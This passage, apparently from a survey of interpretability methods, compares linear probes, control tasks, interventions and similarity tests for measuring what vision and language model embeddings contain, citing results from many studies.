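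Training can change how easy the information is to extract, and this is the main reason for keeping probes linear. Pimentel and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the bound. They argue that researchers who want to estimate mutual information should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex, and that there is no difference between a probe learning a task and an embedding encoding it. This follows from their definition, which also makes CLIP's embeddings no better than pixels. They acknowledge the problem and recommend that future work concentrate on ease of extraction. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) does so by measuring how much an observer could extract with limited data, which, unlike mutual information, can increase when a model processes its input.

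### Control tasks

When the goal is to measure how easily information can be extracted, it matters how much of the task the probe itself learns. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They used ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector that depends on its sentence, and trained probes on these vectors to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags.

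The control task assigns a random tag to each word in the vocabulary and uses it for every occurrence of that word. For example, "run" might always be tagged as an adverb. ELMo can't have learned these tags in pre-training, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Most words in the test sentences also appear in the training sentences, so memorising tags improves test accuracy too.

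| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and almost 22 points on the random one, so the larger probe's extra accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo stores parts of speech in a nonlinear form. But even the linear probe got 71% of the random tags right. Restricting it to rank 10 barely lowered its accuracy on the real task and made it more selective. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, didn't reliably help.

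Linear probes miss some things. On the harder task of finding which word each word depends on grammatically, a probe with a hidden layer scored 92% and a bilinear probe (roughly the linear equivalent for pairs of words) scored 89%. But the probe with a hidden layer also scored 93% on that task's random control, so its lead is hard to interpret.

Control tasks can also change how researchers compare layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer because it is closer to the input, and that the probe used the words' identities to predict their parts of speech. If so, the small lead in accuracy doesn't show that the first layer represents parts of speech better.

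### Untrained encoders and limited data

Another way to separate the model's contribution from the probe's is to fit the same probe to an untrained encoder. Zhang and Bowman (2018) did this with recurrent networks in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. The untrained network scored within 3 points of the best trained one on part-of-speech tagging, and within 8 points on a finer grammatical task with 1,327 tags. Its scores would have looked like evidence of linguistic knowledge if they had been reported alone.

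When the probes had only 1% of the labelled sentences to train on, the best trained network lost 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on the finer task. The untrained network fell below every trained one and below a baseline that gives each word its most common tag. Zhang and Bowman suspected that probes on the untrained network had been memorising combinations of neighbouring words. They then trained probes to name a nearby word, and the untrained network did better than any trained one.

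An untrained baseline shows that training mattered, but not which part of the training. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) tested whether language models' embeddings of code are structured like a vision encoder's embeddings of the corresponding images. Both a text-only model and a model further trained with images beat the randomly initialised control, at least in the middle layers. But the two trained models scored almost the same, so there was little sign that the visual training added anything.

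Limiting the data leaves researchers with an arbitrary choice of how far to limit it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, removed most of that choice by measuring how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the embeddings. In one version of their method, the sender transmits a small first block of labels without any help. Both sides train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With $K$ classes and blocks ending at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S$, the total is

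$$L = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{s=2}^{S}\;\sum_{j=t_{s-1}+1}^{t_s} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{s-1}(y_j \mid z_j)}$$

where $q_{s-1}$ is the probe after training on the first $t_{s-1}$ labels. This adds up the probe's errors on new data at every stage of its training, so the total is small only if the probe predicts well early on.

Voita and Titov measured description length, the amount of data needed to send the labels, on Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's bottom layer, which ignores context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones 173. Ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order in eight of ten probe settings, while ranking them by description length gave the right order in all ten. Description length also separated trained from untrained versions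 of ELMo more clearly. On grammatical relations between words, the probe's accuracy was 94% with the trained version and 90% with the untrained one, while the labels took 74 and 106 kilobits respectively.

Worst-case bounds are of little use for estimating how many labels a probe needs, because real probes need far fewer than the bounds suggest. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a textbook bound on how far a fitted classifier can fall short of the best one of its kind. For embeddings of 4,096 numbers, the paper calculates that about 40,000 examples would keep the shortfall within 5 points. This figure is too low because the paper counts $2^{32} \times 4097$ possible settings for a probe with 4,097 weights of 32 bits each, when there are $(2^{32})^{4097}$. With the correct count, the same formula gives about 73 million examples.

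Their method for checking whether a test set is large enough is more helpful. To compare two probes, researchers run a pilot study, repeatedly draw test sets of a given size from it, and count how often a significance test detects the difference between the probes. That size is large enough if the test detects the difference at least 80% of the time.

The simplest way to check whether a probe has enough training data is to plot its accuracy against the number of labels. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) did this for a probe that reads one of ten emotions from a language model's internal vectors. Accuracy was 58.7% with 80 examples per emotion, 61.6% with 160, 63.2% with 240 and 63.6% with 320. The curve was nearly flat by the end, so the probe probably had enough data. A classifier that used only the text's word statistics scored 54.6%, a much more demanding comparison than the 10% expected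 from guessing.

### The dispute over control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues object that the ideal solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task is a lookup table that returns the tag a word had in training, or the most common tag if the word is new. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though people memorise a lot of what they know about language. This objection has force if the aim is to measure all the information in an embedding. But researchers who want to find out what pre-training contributed want to exclude facts that the probe memorised from its own labels.

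Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a more damaging problem in *Probing via Prompting*, which compared three ways of reading parts of speech from GPT-2, an early model in OpenAI's GPT series. Two were ordinary probes. The third left the model's weights unchanged and trained a set of vectors placed before the input, so that the model itself produced the part-of-speech tag. They ran all three on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights.

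| Method | Model | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Trained | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 |
| Linear probe | Random weights | 38.8% | 35.8% | 3.1 |
| Probe with hidden layers | Trained | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 |
| Probe with hidden layers | Random weights | 47.9% | 45.7% | 2.2 |
| Tuned prefix | Trained | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 |
| Tuned prefix | Random weights | 13.1% | 7.7% | 5.5 |

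The tuned prefix has the worst selectivity of the three methods on the trained model, because it learned the random tags best. It ranks best when the untrained model is used as the control, because it learned almost nothing there (always guessing the most common part of speech scores 12.6%). Accuracy on random tags was much lower on the untrained model for every method, so it depends on the embeddings as well as the probe.

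Hewitt and Liang's results show the same effect. Their linear probe got 71% of the random tags right from ELMo's first layer, 65% from the second and 76% from an untrained network. They used such differences to argue that the first layer makes words easier to identify. So selectivity is a reasonable way to choose between probes on the same embeddings, but a difference in selectivity between two models may only reflect how easily a probe can identify inputs from each model's embeddings.

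The two papers also use different kinds of untrained model. Hewitt and Liang's untrained network, which kept ELMo's learned word embeddings, made memorising easier, whereas randomising all of GPT-2's weights, as Li and colleagues did, made it harder. Studies that report a "random baseline" therefore need to specify which weights were random.

### Controls in current work

Control tasks of the original kind are hard to apply to images. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) points out that they test whether a probe memorises words, and that it is less clear how to extend them to properties of whole sentences. Whole images pose the same difficulty because they rarely repeat. Many researchers instead shuffle the labels among the examples. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) did this for LLaVA-NeXT, a generative vision-language model. With shuffled labels, probes on the model's image embeddings scored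 10% on broad object classes, 5% on dog breeds, 25% on spatial arrangement and 24% on counting. The paper takes these low scores as support for its probes.

Tests with shuffled labels are weaker evidence than they seem. If every image has its own random label, memorising the training images doesn't help with new ones, so even a probe that can memorise a great deal would score close to chance. Shuffling can reveal duplicates shared between the training and test sets, or the score a probe gets from label frequencies alone, but it can't measure memorisation as Hewitt and Liang did with repeated words. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of video-language models, gives a similar warning about one of its own controls. Every example had the same input vector at that point in the model, so the probe had to score exactly 0.5.

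A better control assigns random labels according to the feature the probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a language model's written reasoning will produce the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, so that a probe can learn only the average success rate there. The real probes beat this second control by an average of 0.28 in area under the ROC curve for one model and 0.26 for the other. For images, the control for a probe that tells indoor dogs from outdoor dogs could give each breed a random label.

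Researchers also increasingly compare probes with classifiers that never see the model's embeddings. *Excess Separability* (2026) requires a comparison with the strongest possible classifier built from surface differences in the data, and a task with random labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares its probes with a classifier that uses short strings of characters from the text. *Have I Seen Enough?* uses probes to test whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question, and compares them with the elapsed time and with simple statistics of brightness, contrast and motion. Those statistics alone scored between 0.58 and 0.66, where chance is 0.5.

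No single control can rule out every problem with a probe. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) tested probes that distinguish Alzheimer's patients from healthy people using recordings of brain activity. One probe scored 0.84 with the real diagnoses and averaged 0.50 when the diagnoses were randomly shuffled 100 times. The probe's score clearly depended on the real diagnoses, but the paper notes that this doesn't show whether the pre-trained encoder was any better than a random one.

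A survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recommends control tasks, probes no more complex than necessary, results for every layer instead of only the best one, and repeated runs with different seeds and data splits. It also recommends causal tests, because a probe can pass all of these checks even if the model never uses the information the probe detects.

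## The case that neither test shows what a model uses

The controls in the last section check whether a probe memorised labels, took a shortcut or would have scored as well on an untrained encoder. They do not show whether the model's later layers rely on the information the probe detects. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) use probes heavily but warn that a probe may draw on features "that the model ignores or uses for unrelated computations".

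The same objection applies to similarity scores whenever the embeddings feed a generative model. LLaVA-OneVision, for example, doesn't compute such a score. Its language model receives a vector for each image patch, and it omits the text encoder that was originally paired with the image encoder. Both tests therefore measure what a researcher can extract from the vectors, which may differ from what the model extracts.

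Suppose an internal vector is $h = (h_1, h_2)$, where $h_2$ is +1 if an arrow in the picture points right and -1 if it points left. Suppose also that the later layers answer "right" whenever $u \cdot h > 0$, with $u = (1, 0)$. A probe with weights $w = (0, 1)$ gets every arrow right, but the model's answer depends only on $h_1$. Moving the vector a distance $\alpha$ along the probe's direction gives the model a score of

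$$u \cdot (h + \alpha w) = u \cdot h + \alpha\,(u \cdot w)$$

and since $u \cdot w = 0$, the score stays the same however large $\alpha$ is. The algebra is no different if $w$ is a text embedding from a similarity test.

The model might still answer well. If $h_1$ happens to have the same sign as $h_2$ in 90% of the test images, the model is right 90% of the time, the probe is always right, and the two mostly agree. These scores don't show that the model ignores $h_2$, but changing $h_2$ would, because the model's answer would stay the same.

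### What an intervention adds

One common intervention swaps internal vectors between two runs of the same model:

1. Take two images that differ only in the property of interest, and ask the same question about both.
2. Copy the internal vectors at a chosen layer and position from the first run into the second.
3. Let the rest of the model finish the second run, and check whether the answer changes to the one that fits the first image.

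Researchers can also overwrite vectors with zeros or an average vector to see whether the model does worse without them. They can steer the model, which means pushing a vector along a chosen direction. A simpler option is to edit part of the image. This shows whether the answer depends on that part, but not where inside the model the information gets lost.

An intervention that overwrites vectors can damage a model in general, so a good experiment also overwrites the same number of vectors elsewhere for comparison. Swapping two vectors changes everything that differs between them, so it can show that a place in the model matters without showing that the probe's direction does. If an intervention has no effect, the information may still have reached the answer by another route.

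### Diagrams and charts

In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) generated simple diagrams of five lettered nodes joined by arrows. They asked Qwen3-VL 8B about eleven properties, with 100 diagrams for each possible answer. The model named the colour of node A correctly 96% of the time and could tell whether an arrow joined A and B 81% of the time. When asked which way that arrow pointed, it scored 54%, where chance is 50%. Three other models scored between 49% and 50% on the same question.

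The researchers then trained linear probes on the model's internal vectors. In a pilot, some probes reached 100% accuracy by reporting the colour of any patch they were given, without detecting whether it belonged to node A. The researchers removed this shortcut by adding training diagrams that had no node A and were labelled "absent". The final tests used node layouts that were not in the probes' training data. A probe could recover the arrow's direction from the vectors at the words that name the two nodes in the question, and its accuracy stayed high up to the last layer.

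The paper plots the probes' accuracies without giving the numbers, and it counts anything above chance as a success. For image patches it reports the best patch in each layer, which has the same problem as reporting the best prompt. With 200 test diagrams and two possible answers, the best of 256 patches would score about 60% even if every probe's answers were random and independent of the others'. Even with this selection, accuracy on arrow direction stayed near chance in the image patches, so the evidence that the model represents it comes from probes on the question's words. For a second hard property, whether a two-step path leads from A to B, even those probes were only slightly above chance.

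Yoshida and colleagues also intervened by overwriting vectors with the dataset's average vector wherever a probe had beaten chance. As a control, they overwrote the same number of vectors chosen at random. For node shape, accuracy fell 56 points further than in the control when they overwrote vectors late in the vision encoder, and 52 points further when they did so at the start of the language model. For arrow direction, the difference was never more than 2 points, but accuracy started at 54% and had almost no room to fall. The intervention therefore couldn't confirm that the model uses these vectors for questions it answers poorly, which are the ones where the probes and the answers disagree.

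Tartaglini and colleagues generated 768 scatter plots with up to 16 points, each point with its own combination of colour and shape, and asked three models for the coordinates of a named point. They then trained probes to predict the coordinates from each model's vision encoder.

| Model | Correct answers | Probe on vision encoder |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 11B | 64% | 100% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 42% | 100% |
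| InternVL3 14B | 92% | 100% |

For LLaMA-3.2, each probe had 1,200 training images and received the concatenated vectors of all 1,601 patches, about two million numbers per image. The test images used combinations of $x$ and $y$ that were absent from training, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising what each spot on the plot looks like when it holds a red star. The paper reports no control with random labels. A comparison with an untrained encoder would also have helped, since the position of a coloured shape is easy to find in the pixels.

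Probes on the language model did worse than probes on the encoder. Their accuracy dropped sharply in LLaVA-OneVision, rose gradually in LLaMA-3.2 without reaching the encoder's level, and stayed fairly high in InternVL3, which also gave the best answers. These probes used only the vectors for the prompt's words, so a low score means the coordinates had not reached those vectors in a linear form.

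Swapping the vectors of the patches that show the data points between two plots always changed the answer at the encoder's first layer. This is expected, because swapping them that early amounts to swapping the pictures. In deeper layers, swapping only those vectors worked less often, and swapping the whole layer worked better than swapping either the data points or the background alone. The answers therefore depend on the encoder's output, but in the deeper layers the relevant information has spread beyond the patches that show the points.

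The researchers also gave the models the correct coordinates as text. LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision then did substantially better on the basic questions, such as which point is highest, so a large part of their problem was reading the coordinates from the image. GPT-5 did not have this problem and answered all the coordinate questions correctly.

### Blurring the part that matters

Genpei Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, intervened on the image instead. For each question, an object detector found the region that the question was about, and a strong blur covered it. The effect on the model is

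$$\mathrm{VSI} = \mathrm{KL}\big(f(\cdot \mid x, q)\,\|\,f(\cdot \mid x_\sigma, q)\big)$$

where $f$ gives the model's probabilities for the next word or word fragment, $q$ is the question, $x$ is the original image and $x_\sigma$ is the blurred one. A value near zero means that the blur made almost no difference. Across six models and three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of questions had a value below 0.05. Blurring the whole image was another matter: in a sample of 200 questions for Qwen3-VL, only 6% stayed below 0.05.

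To test whether the vision encoders' features contained information about the blur, Zhang took 83 images on which Qwen3-VL had been insensitive to it and trained a probe on each model's encoder to tell the blurred versions from the originals. Zhang kept both versions of each image in the same part of the data split. The probes were right 72% to 79% of the time, while each model's most likely next token changed on only 2% to 11% of the same images. On a comparison set where Qwen3-VL had been sensitive to the blur, the probes were right 86% to 91% of the time and the models' outputs changed more often.

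The paper subtracts the share of changed outputs from the probe's accuracy and reports a gap of at least 0.65 for every model. This figure exaggerates the disagreement, because the probe would be right 50% of the time by guessing. An encoder that had lost all trace of the blur would still produce a gap of 0.5 if the outputs never changed. The images were also chosen because Qwen3-VL's output had hardly changed, so its 2% rate of changed outputs was almost guaranteed. The other five models' rates of 6% to 11% are better evidence.

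A more basic problem is that the probe detects blur, but the questions given to the models were not about blur. If a blurred spoon is still recognisable, a model that says there is a spoon should not change its answer. On a benchmark about which objects are present, Qwen3-VL correctly answered 89.5% of its least sensitive fifth of questions and 100% of its most sensitive fifth, so most of the answers that didn't change were right. On another benchmark, the least sensitive fifth had the lower error rate, 15% compared with 25%. A stronger experiment would change the image in a way that changes the correct answer.

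### A worker near an excavator

Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, did this with photographs of construction sites. Zhou removed all the workers from each scene and pasted one back in, once close to an excavator and once well clear of it. The two positions were at a similar height, so that models could not infer the answer from vertical position. Manual checks left 355 pairs, or 710 images. The study asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B whether the worker was in danger of being struck, with "HAZARD" and "SAFE" as the only permitted answers.

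Qwen labelled 85% of the near images hazardous, but also 74% of the far ones. InternVL labelled all 710 images hazardous. A linear probe on each model's internal vectors separated near images from far ones much better than the model's answers did. Zhou tested each pair with a probe fitted without either of its images, so that the probe couldn't succeed by recognising the scene.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
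|---|---|---|
| Probe, area under the ROC curve | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Model's hazard score, area under the ROC curve | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Probe, balanced accuracy | 75% | 83% |
| Model's answer, balanced accuracy | 55% | 50% |

(Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on near images and the accuracy on far ones.)

It would be easy to conclude that the models ignore where the worker is. They don't quite. Within a pair, Qwen gave the near image the higher hazard score 79% of the time, and InternVL did so 73% of the time. Zhou describes the score as

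$$S = b + \Delta r + \varepsilon$$

where $r$ is 0 for a far worker and 1 for a near one, $b$ is the average score of far images, $\Delta$ is the effect of moving the worker closer, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The model answers "HAZARD" when $S$ is above zero. For Qwen, $b$ was 0.68 and $\Delta$ was 0.62. On this scale, an average far image gets a 66% probability of "HAZARD" and an average near image gets 79%. For InternVL, $b$ was 8.03 and $\Delta$ only 1.03, so moving the worker had no chance of changing the answer.

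To find the source of the high starting score, Zhou ran the models on the same scenes without a worker. Qwen called 11% of them hazardous. Adding a distant worker raised its score by 1.48 on average, and moving that worker next to the excavator raised it by another 0.62. Qwen was therefore responding mostly to a worker and an excavator both being in the scene. InternVL called every scene hazardous even without a worker.

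The next step was to intervene inside Qwen. In this set-up, which used lower-resolution images, Qwen answered correctly for 86% of near images and 22% of far images.

| Intervention on Qwen2.5-VL | Effect |
|---|---|
| Swap the late internal state at the end of the prompt between the near and far image | The near image now gets the lower hazard score |
| Remove the eight attention heads whose attention to the image differed most between near and far | The gap between near and far scores shrinks by about 11% |
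| Steer away from a direction that distinguishes false alarms from correct "SAFE" answers | Accuracy on far images changes by 0.3 points |
| Steer every image along a direction chosen to lower the scores of far images | Roughly the same trade-off as moving the threshold for "HAZARD" |
| Steer in the same way, but only when the relation probe indicates a distant worker | 58% of far images and 78% of near images correct |

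The swap is the clearest evidence of use. If a state carries the whole difference between two images, swapping it should reverse the gap between their scores, a change of twice the original gap. Swapping the state at layer 26 produced about that change, so information that separates near from far reaches the end of the model and affects the score. But the swap replaced the entire state, so it doesn't show that the model uses the direction the probe found.

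The third row resembles the toy example at the start of this section. A probe distinguished Qwen's false alarms from its correct "SAFE" answers with an area under the curve of 0.80, yet steering along the probe's direction had almost no effect. The direction predicted false alarms well but apparently did not cause them.

The last row shows that the information would be enough to improve the answers. The model got 78% of near images and 58% of far ones right, whereas moving the threshold to reach the same 78% would have given only 36% on far images. But the probe supplied the information from outside, so the result doesn't show that Qwen uses it unaided. None of the steering in this series changed any of InternVL's answers.

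It is also unclear what the relation probe had learned. Zhou applied it to 140 unedited photographs, each showing a worker and an excavator, half of them with a violation of the safety rule. The probe's area under the curve was 0.52, no better than guessing. Some drop was likely, because people labeled these photographs by judging the excavator's reach instead of using distance in the picture, and real scenes have several workers and awkward viewpoints. But a drop this large suggests that the probe relied on something specific to the edited images. The claim that Qwen represents the worker's position but gives it too little weight is therefore secure only for those images.

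### Closeness to a training target

The studies described so far test probes. In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang and colleagues also intervened on vectors that developers judge by cosine similarity. These were the extra vectors in their five model versions, where accuracy had a correlation of -0.94 with the vectors' similarity to their training targets. While each version was running, the researchers set the vectors to zero, added noise to them at three strengths, or replaced them with the vectors from another example.

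None of these 25 tests changed accuracy by more than 4.2 points (8 of the 191 questions). Replacing a version's vectors with those from another example changed accuracy by between -0.5 and +2.6 points. Zeroing them slightly improved one of the versions with the highest cosine similarity. Yet the five versions differed from one another in accuracy by up to 15 points. The researchers conclude that training the vectors to match their targets affected accuracy mainly by changing the language model's shared weights, and that the finished model largely bypasses the vectors.

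The bypass is better supported than the correlation, which has only five data points. Two of them, the versions that build up their vectors in stages, are nearly identical, with cosines of 0.78 and 0.77 and scores of 57%. The other three have cosines between 0.46 and 0.56 and score 70% to 72%. Among those three, the correlation is about +0.7. Three points are too few to establish a positive relationship, but they show that the overall correlation of -0.94 mostly reflects the difference between the two groups of models. The paper's finer conclusions, that one version's own vectors help while another's hurt, have even weaker support because they rest on differences of one to three questions.

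The cosine here also differs from a similarity test because it compares a vector with the single target that training pushed it towards, not with several candidate descriptions. A high cosine shows that training achieved that part of its objective, but it is little evidence of whether CLIP's scores can identify a cat. In both cases, researchers need an intervention to show that a model relies on a vector, even if the vector resembles something meaningful.

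### Using presence to locate a failure

Defenders of these tests can accept all of this and still find them useful, because a wrong answer alone doesn't show where the model failed. Zhou lists three possible causes of a false alarm, each with its own remedy. The model may have missed the worker or the excavator, and so need a better vision encoder. It may have seen both but failed to represent the distance between them, and so need training on spatial relations. Or it may have represented the distance but given it too little weight, in which case better vision would not help.

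Probes can help separate these cases. Of Qwen's 263 false alarms on the edited images, the probes failed to detect one of the objects in 22, and the relation probe gave a wrong reading in 47. In another 154, the probes detected both objects and correctly placed the worker far away. Zhou assigns the remaining 40 to a late decision stage. All of these counts are possible even if the model did not use what the probes found.

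Tartaglini and colleagues reason in the same way about their charts. They attribute the main failure to the transfer of information from the vision encoder to the language model, since the coordinates were available in all three encoders. This is plausible, but a successful probe on the encoder can't establish it alone, because the coordinates may be in a form that the language model was never trained to use. The drop between encoder and language model is more informative than the probe's 100% on the encoder.

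Further training offers a check on such a diagnosis. Yoshida and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on 4,900 examples from their diagrams, once with the vision encoder frozen and once with both parts trainable:

| Property | Before | Language model only | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of an arrow | 54% | 71% | 73% |
| Existence of a two-step path | 56% | 59% | 68% |

For arrow direction, most of the improvement came without training the encoder, so its output must already have contained much of what the language model needed. The probes' accuracy also changed little after fine-tuning, which is consistent with the model having learned to use existing information. For two-step paths, training the encoder made a large difference, so part of that failure probably lay in the encoder. The earlier probe results were weak evidence of this, because the path was the property that the probes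 could barely recover.

The researchers also looked for a reason the language model might not have learned about arrows earlier. Using a language model as judge, they found descriptions of an arrow's direction in only 161 of 558,128 pre-training examples and 646 of 665,298 instruction examples in the public training data of LLaVA-1.5, another model they tested. This is only suggestive for Qwen3-VL, whose training data they did not examine.

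Whether a model uses some information also matters less to someone who plans to read the vectors directly. The developers of an image search engine built on CLIP chose to use cosine similarity, and a company that adds a linear classifier to a frozen encoder has chosen which information to use. They need to know whether the score or classifier works on the images they will process in practice. By that standard, Zhou's relation probe beats both models' own answers on the edited photographs and fails on the unedited ones.

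## How far the two tests agree on image classification

On ordinary image classification, similarity tests and linear probes usually rank datasets and models in nearly the same order, but their absolute scores differ much more. A similarity test is therefore usually better for predicting how a fitted classifier would rank them using the same embeddings than for predicting the classifier's scores.

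### The 2021 comparison

Radford and colleagues ran both tests on CLIP with many datasets. The similarity test's accuracy correlated at 0.82 with that of a linear probe trained on all the labelled images, but it was mostly 10 to 25 points lower. The gap was 3 points or less on only five datasets (STL10, CIFAR10, Food101, OxfordPets and Caltech101), and both methods scored over 90% on all five. Some of the correlation would probably appear with any encoder, because a task with two classes is easier for both methods than one with a thousand.

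The researchers also estimated how many labelled images per class a probe needs to match the similarity test. The median across datasets was 5.4, but the estimates ranged from less than one to 184. On ImageNet, the probe needed 16. On Flowers102 and the satellite photographs of EuroSAT, a probe trained on one labelled image per class beat the similarity test. CLIP also did poorly on the similarity test when the task was to count objects or judge the distance to the nearest car.

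A linear probe trained on one labelled image per class usually does worse than similarity scores, which use no labelled images. The researchers' explanation is that a photo contains many things, and a single example doesn't show which of them the label refers to, whereas a class name specifies the concept directly.

### Newer encoders

Both methods have improved a lot since 2021. Bensaid and colleagues tested several encoders on 11 datasets. The encoders included PE-Core, a contrastive model from *Perception Encoder* (2025), and DINOv3, an image encoder trained without text.

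| Encoder | Similarity test | Fitted, 1 image per class | Fitted, 4 images | Fitted, 16 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (base size) | 65.3% | 71.1% | 76.5% | 81.4% |
| PE-Core (base size) | 79.7% | 82.7% | 85.4% | 88.0% |
| PE-Core (large) | 83.8% | 87.1% | 89.4% | 91.4% |
| DINOv3 | not possible | 62.0% | 78.9% | 86.2% |

For the first three encoders, the fitted classifier also uses the class names. It treats each name as an extra training example, and its penalty pulls the weights towards those derived from the text. This is why it beats the similarity test with only one image per class. A plain linear probe on CLIP scored 46% with one image per class and did not beat the similarity test until it had four.

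The 16-image classifier beats the similarity test by 16 points for CLIP and by under 8 for the large PE-Core. Fitting the classifier removes a similar share of the similarity test's errors in both models, 46% for CLIP and 47% for the large PE-Core. The gap is smaller for PE-Core mainly because its similarity test makes fewer errors, so the smaller gap doesn't show that text-derived weights have caught up with fitted ones.

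The two tests also tend to rank models similarly. *MIEB* (Xiao, Chung and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 50 embedding models, reports average scores on 23 similarity tests and on 22 probing tasks with 16 labelled images per class. For the 20 models with the best overall results, the correlation calculated from these averages is 0.95. The 16 CLIP-style models among them scored 14 to 18 points higher on the probing tasks than on the similarity tests.

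The exceptions are models built from generative vision-language models. Voyage-multimodal-3 beat E5-V in similarity tests, 58% to 50%, but E5-V won with linear probes, 75% to 71%, so someone who ran only the similarity tests would have chosen the weaker model for a trained classifier. E5-V's developers fine-tuned it contrastively on text alone, which may have left its image embeddings less well matched to class names than their content would allow.

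Published gaps also depend on choices that have little to do with what the embeddings contain. *LeVLJEPA* (2026), which compares ways of training vision-language models, trains its probes on features from before the projection and by default uses a single prompt template for its similarity tests. The paper notes that such choices lower its zero-shot scores, which it uses only to compare training methods. Software errors can matter even more. Bensaid and colleagues found that a common library's default settings load CLIP with a slightly wrong activation function, which lowered zero-shot accuracy by up to 16 points.

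### Nearest neighbours as a third test

The nearest-neighbour vote that Wu and colleagues used can serve as a third test. In its simplest form, known as k-nearest neighbours (k-NN), the $k$ labelled images most similar to the new one all count equally:

$$\hat{y}(z) = \arg\max_c \sum_{i \in N_k(z)} [\,y_i = c\,]$$

Here $N_k(z)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest labelled images, and the bracket is 1 if image $i$ has label $c$ and 0 otherwise. k-NN uses the angles between embeddings unchanged, as a similarity test does, but it learns each class from labelled examples, as a probe does, so a badly chosen class name can't affect its predictions.

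Unlike a linear probe, which has only one weight vector per class, k-NN can recognise a class that forms several separate clusters. But it can't learn to ignore directions that are irrelevant to the task, so a failed k-NN test is weaker evidence of missing information than a failed probe. *Perception Encoder* reports that DINOv2-g, an older relative of DINOv3, scores 83.5% on ImageNet with k-NN and 86.5% with a linear probe.

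Volkov and colleagues compared k-NN with text-based classification on ImageNet for five vision-language models. They ran both on the full validation set and on a "Cleaner" subset, about 73% of the images, which leaves out those whose correct label annotators disagreed about. (One of the five, RADIOv2.5, is a model trained to imitate several others, with OpenCLIP's text encoder attached.)

| Model | Text, all images | k-NN, all images | Text, Cleaner | k-NN, Cleaner |
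|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 77.0% | 80.4% | 87.1% | 89.4% |
| SigLIP | 83.0% | 85.3% | 91.9% | 92.4% |
| RADIOv2.5 | 83.5% | 85.6% | 93.0% | 93.2% |
| OpenCLIP | 84.4% | 85.6% | 93.2% | 93.1% |
| SigLIP 2 | 85.0% | 86.6% | 92.9% | 93.1% |

On the full set, k-NN is more accurate than text for every model. On the Cleaner subset, its lead is at most half a percentage point for every model except CLIP. The images in that subset are easier, which would shrink the gap anyway, but k-NN's advantage also shrinks relative to the number of errors. For the four newer models, k-NN makes 8% to 13% fewer errors than text on the full set and at most 6% fewer on the Cleaner subset.

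A likely reason is that k-NN reproduces the dataset's labelling patterns. For instance, the "ram" class contains both domestic rams and wild bighorn sheep, although "bighorn" is a separate class. The same confusion occurs in the training and validation labels, so k-NN's predictions can be marked correct when they repeat it. A text encoder has no access to ImageNet's labels, so it can't learn these mistakes.

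With SigLIP 2, k-NN needed more than 100 labelled images per class to match the 85.0% accuracy of the text-based score. Its best accuracy was 47% with one labelled image per class, 73% with ten, 83% with 100 and 85.4% with 500. The researchers chose the best $k$ on the validation set, but this hardly matters when all the labelled images are used, since every value from 5 to 13 gave between 86.2% and 86.6%.

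On many classes, one method beat the other by 30 to 50 points, a difference that the overall scores don't show. Text tended to do better on visually diverse classes, where a new image may have no close neighbour with the right label. For example, wigs are so varied that k-NN had trouble with them when it had few labelled examples. k-NN can also do worse when the labelled images differ from the test images. ImageNet's training images of canoes show various kinds of boat, while the validation images show only kayaks. Labelled images do better than text where a class name is ambiguous or misleading.

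If someone who knew the test labels picked the best method and settings for each class, accuracy would reach 91.8%. Volkov and colleagues tried to get some of this gain without using those labels. They measured on the training set how often each method was right when it predicted a given class, then trusted the more reliable prediction. This gave 86.9%, about 0.4 points above k-NN alone. The two methods clearly make different errors, but it is hard to tell in advance which prediction to trust.

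### Why text-derived weights lag behind fitted ones

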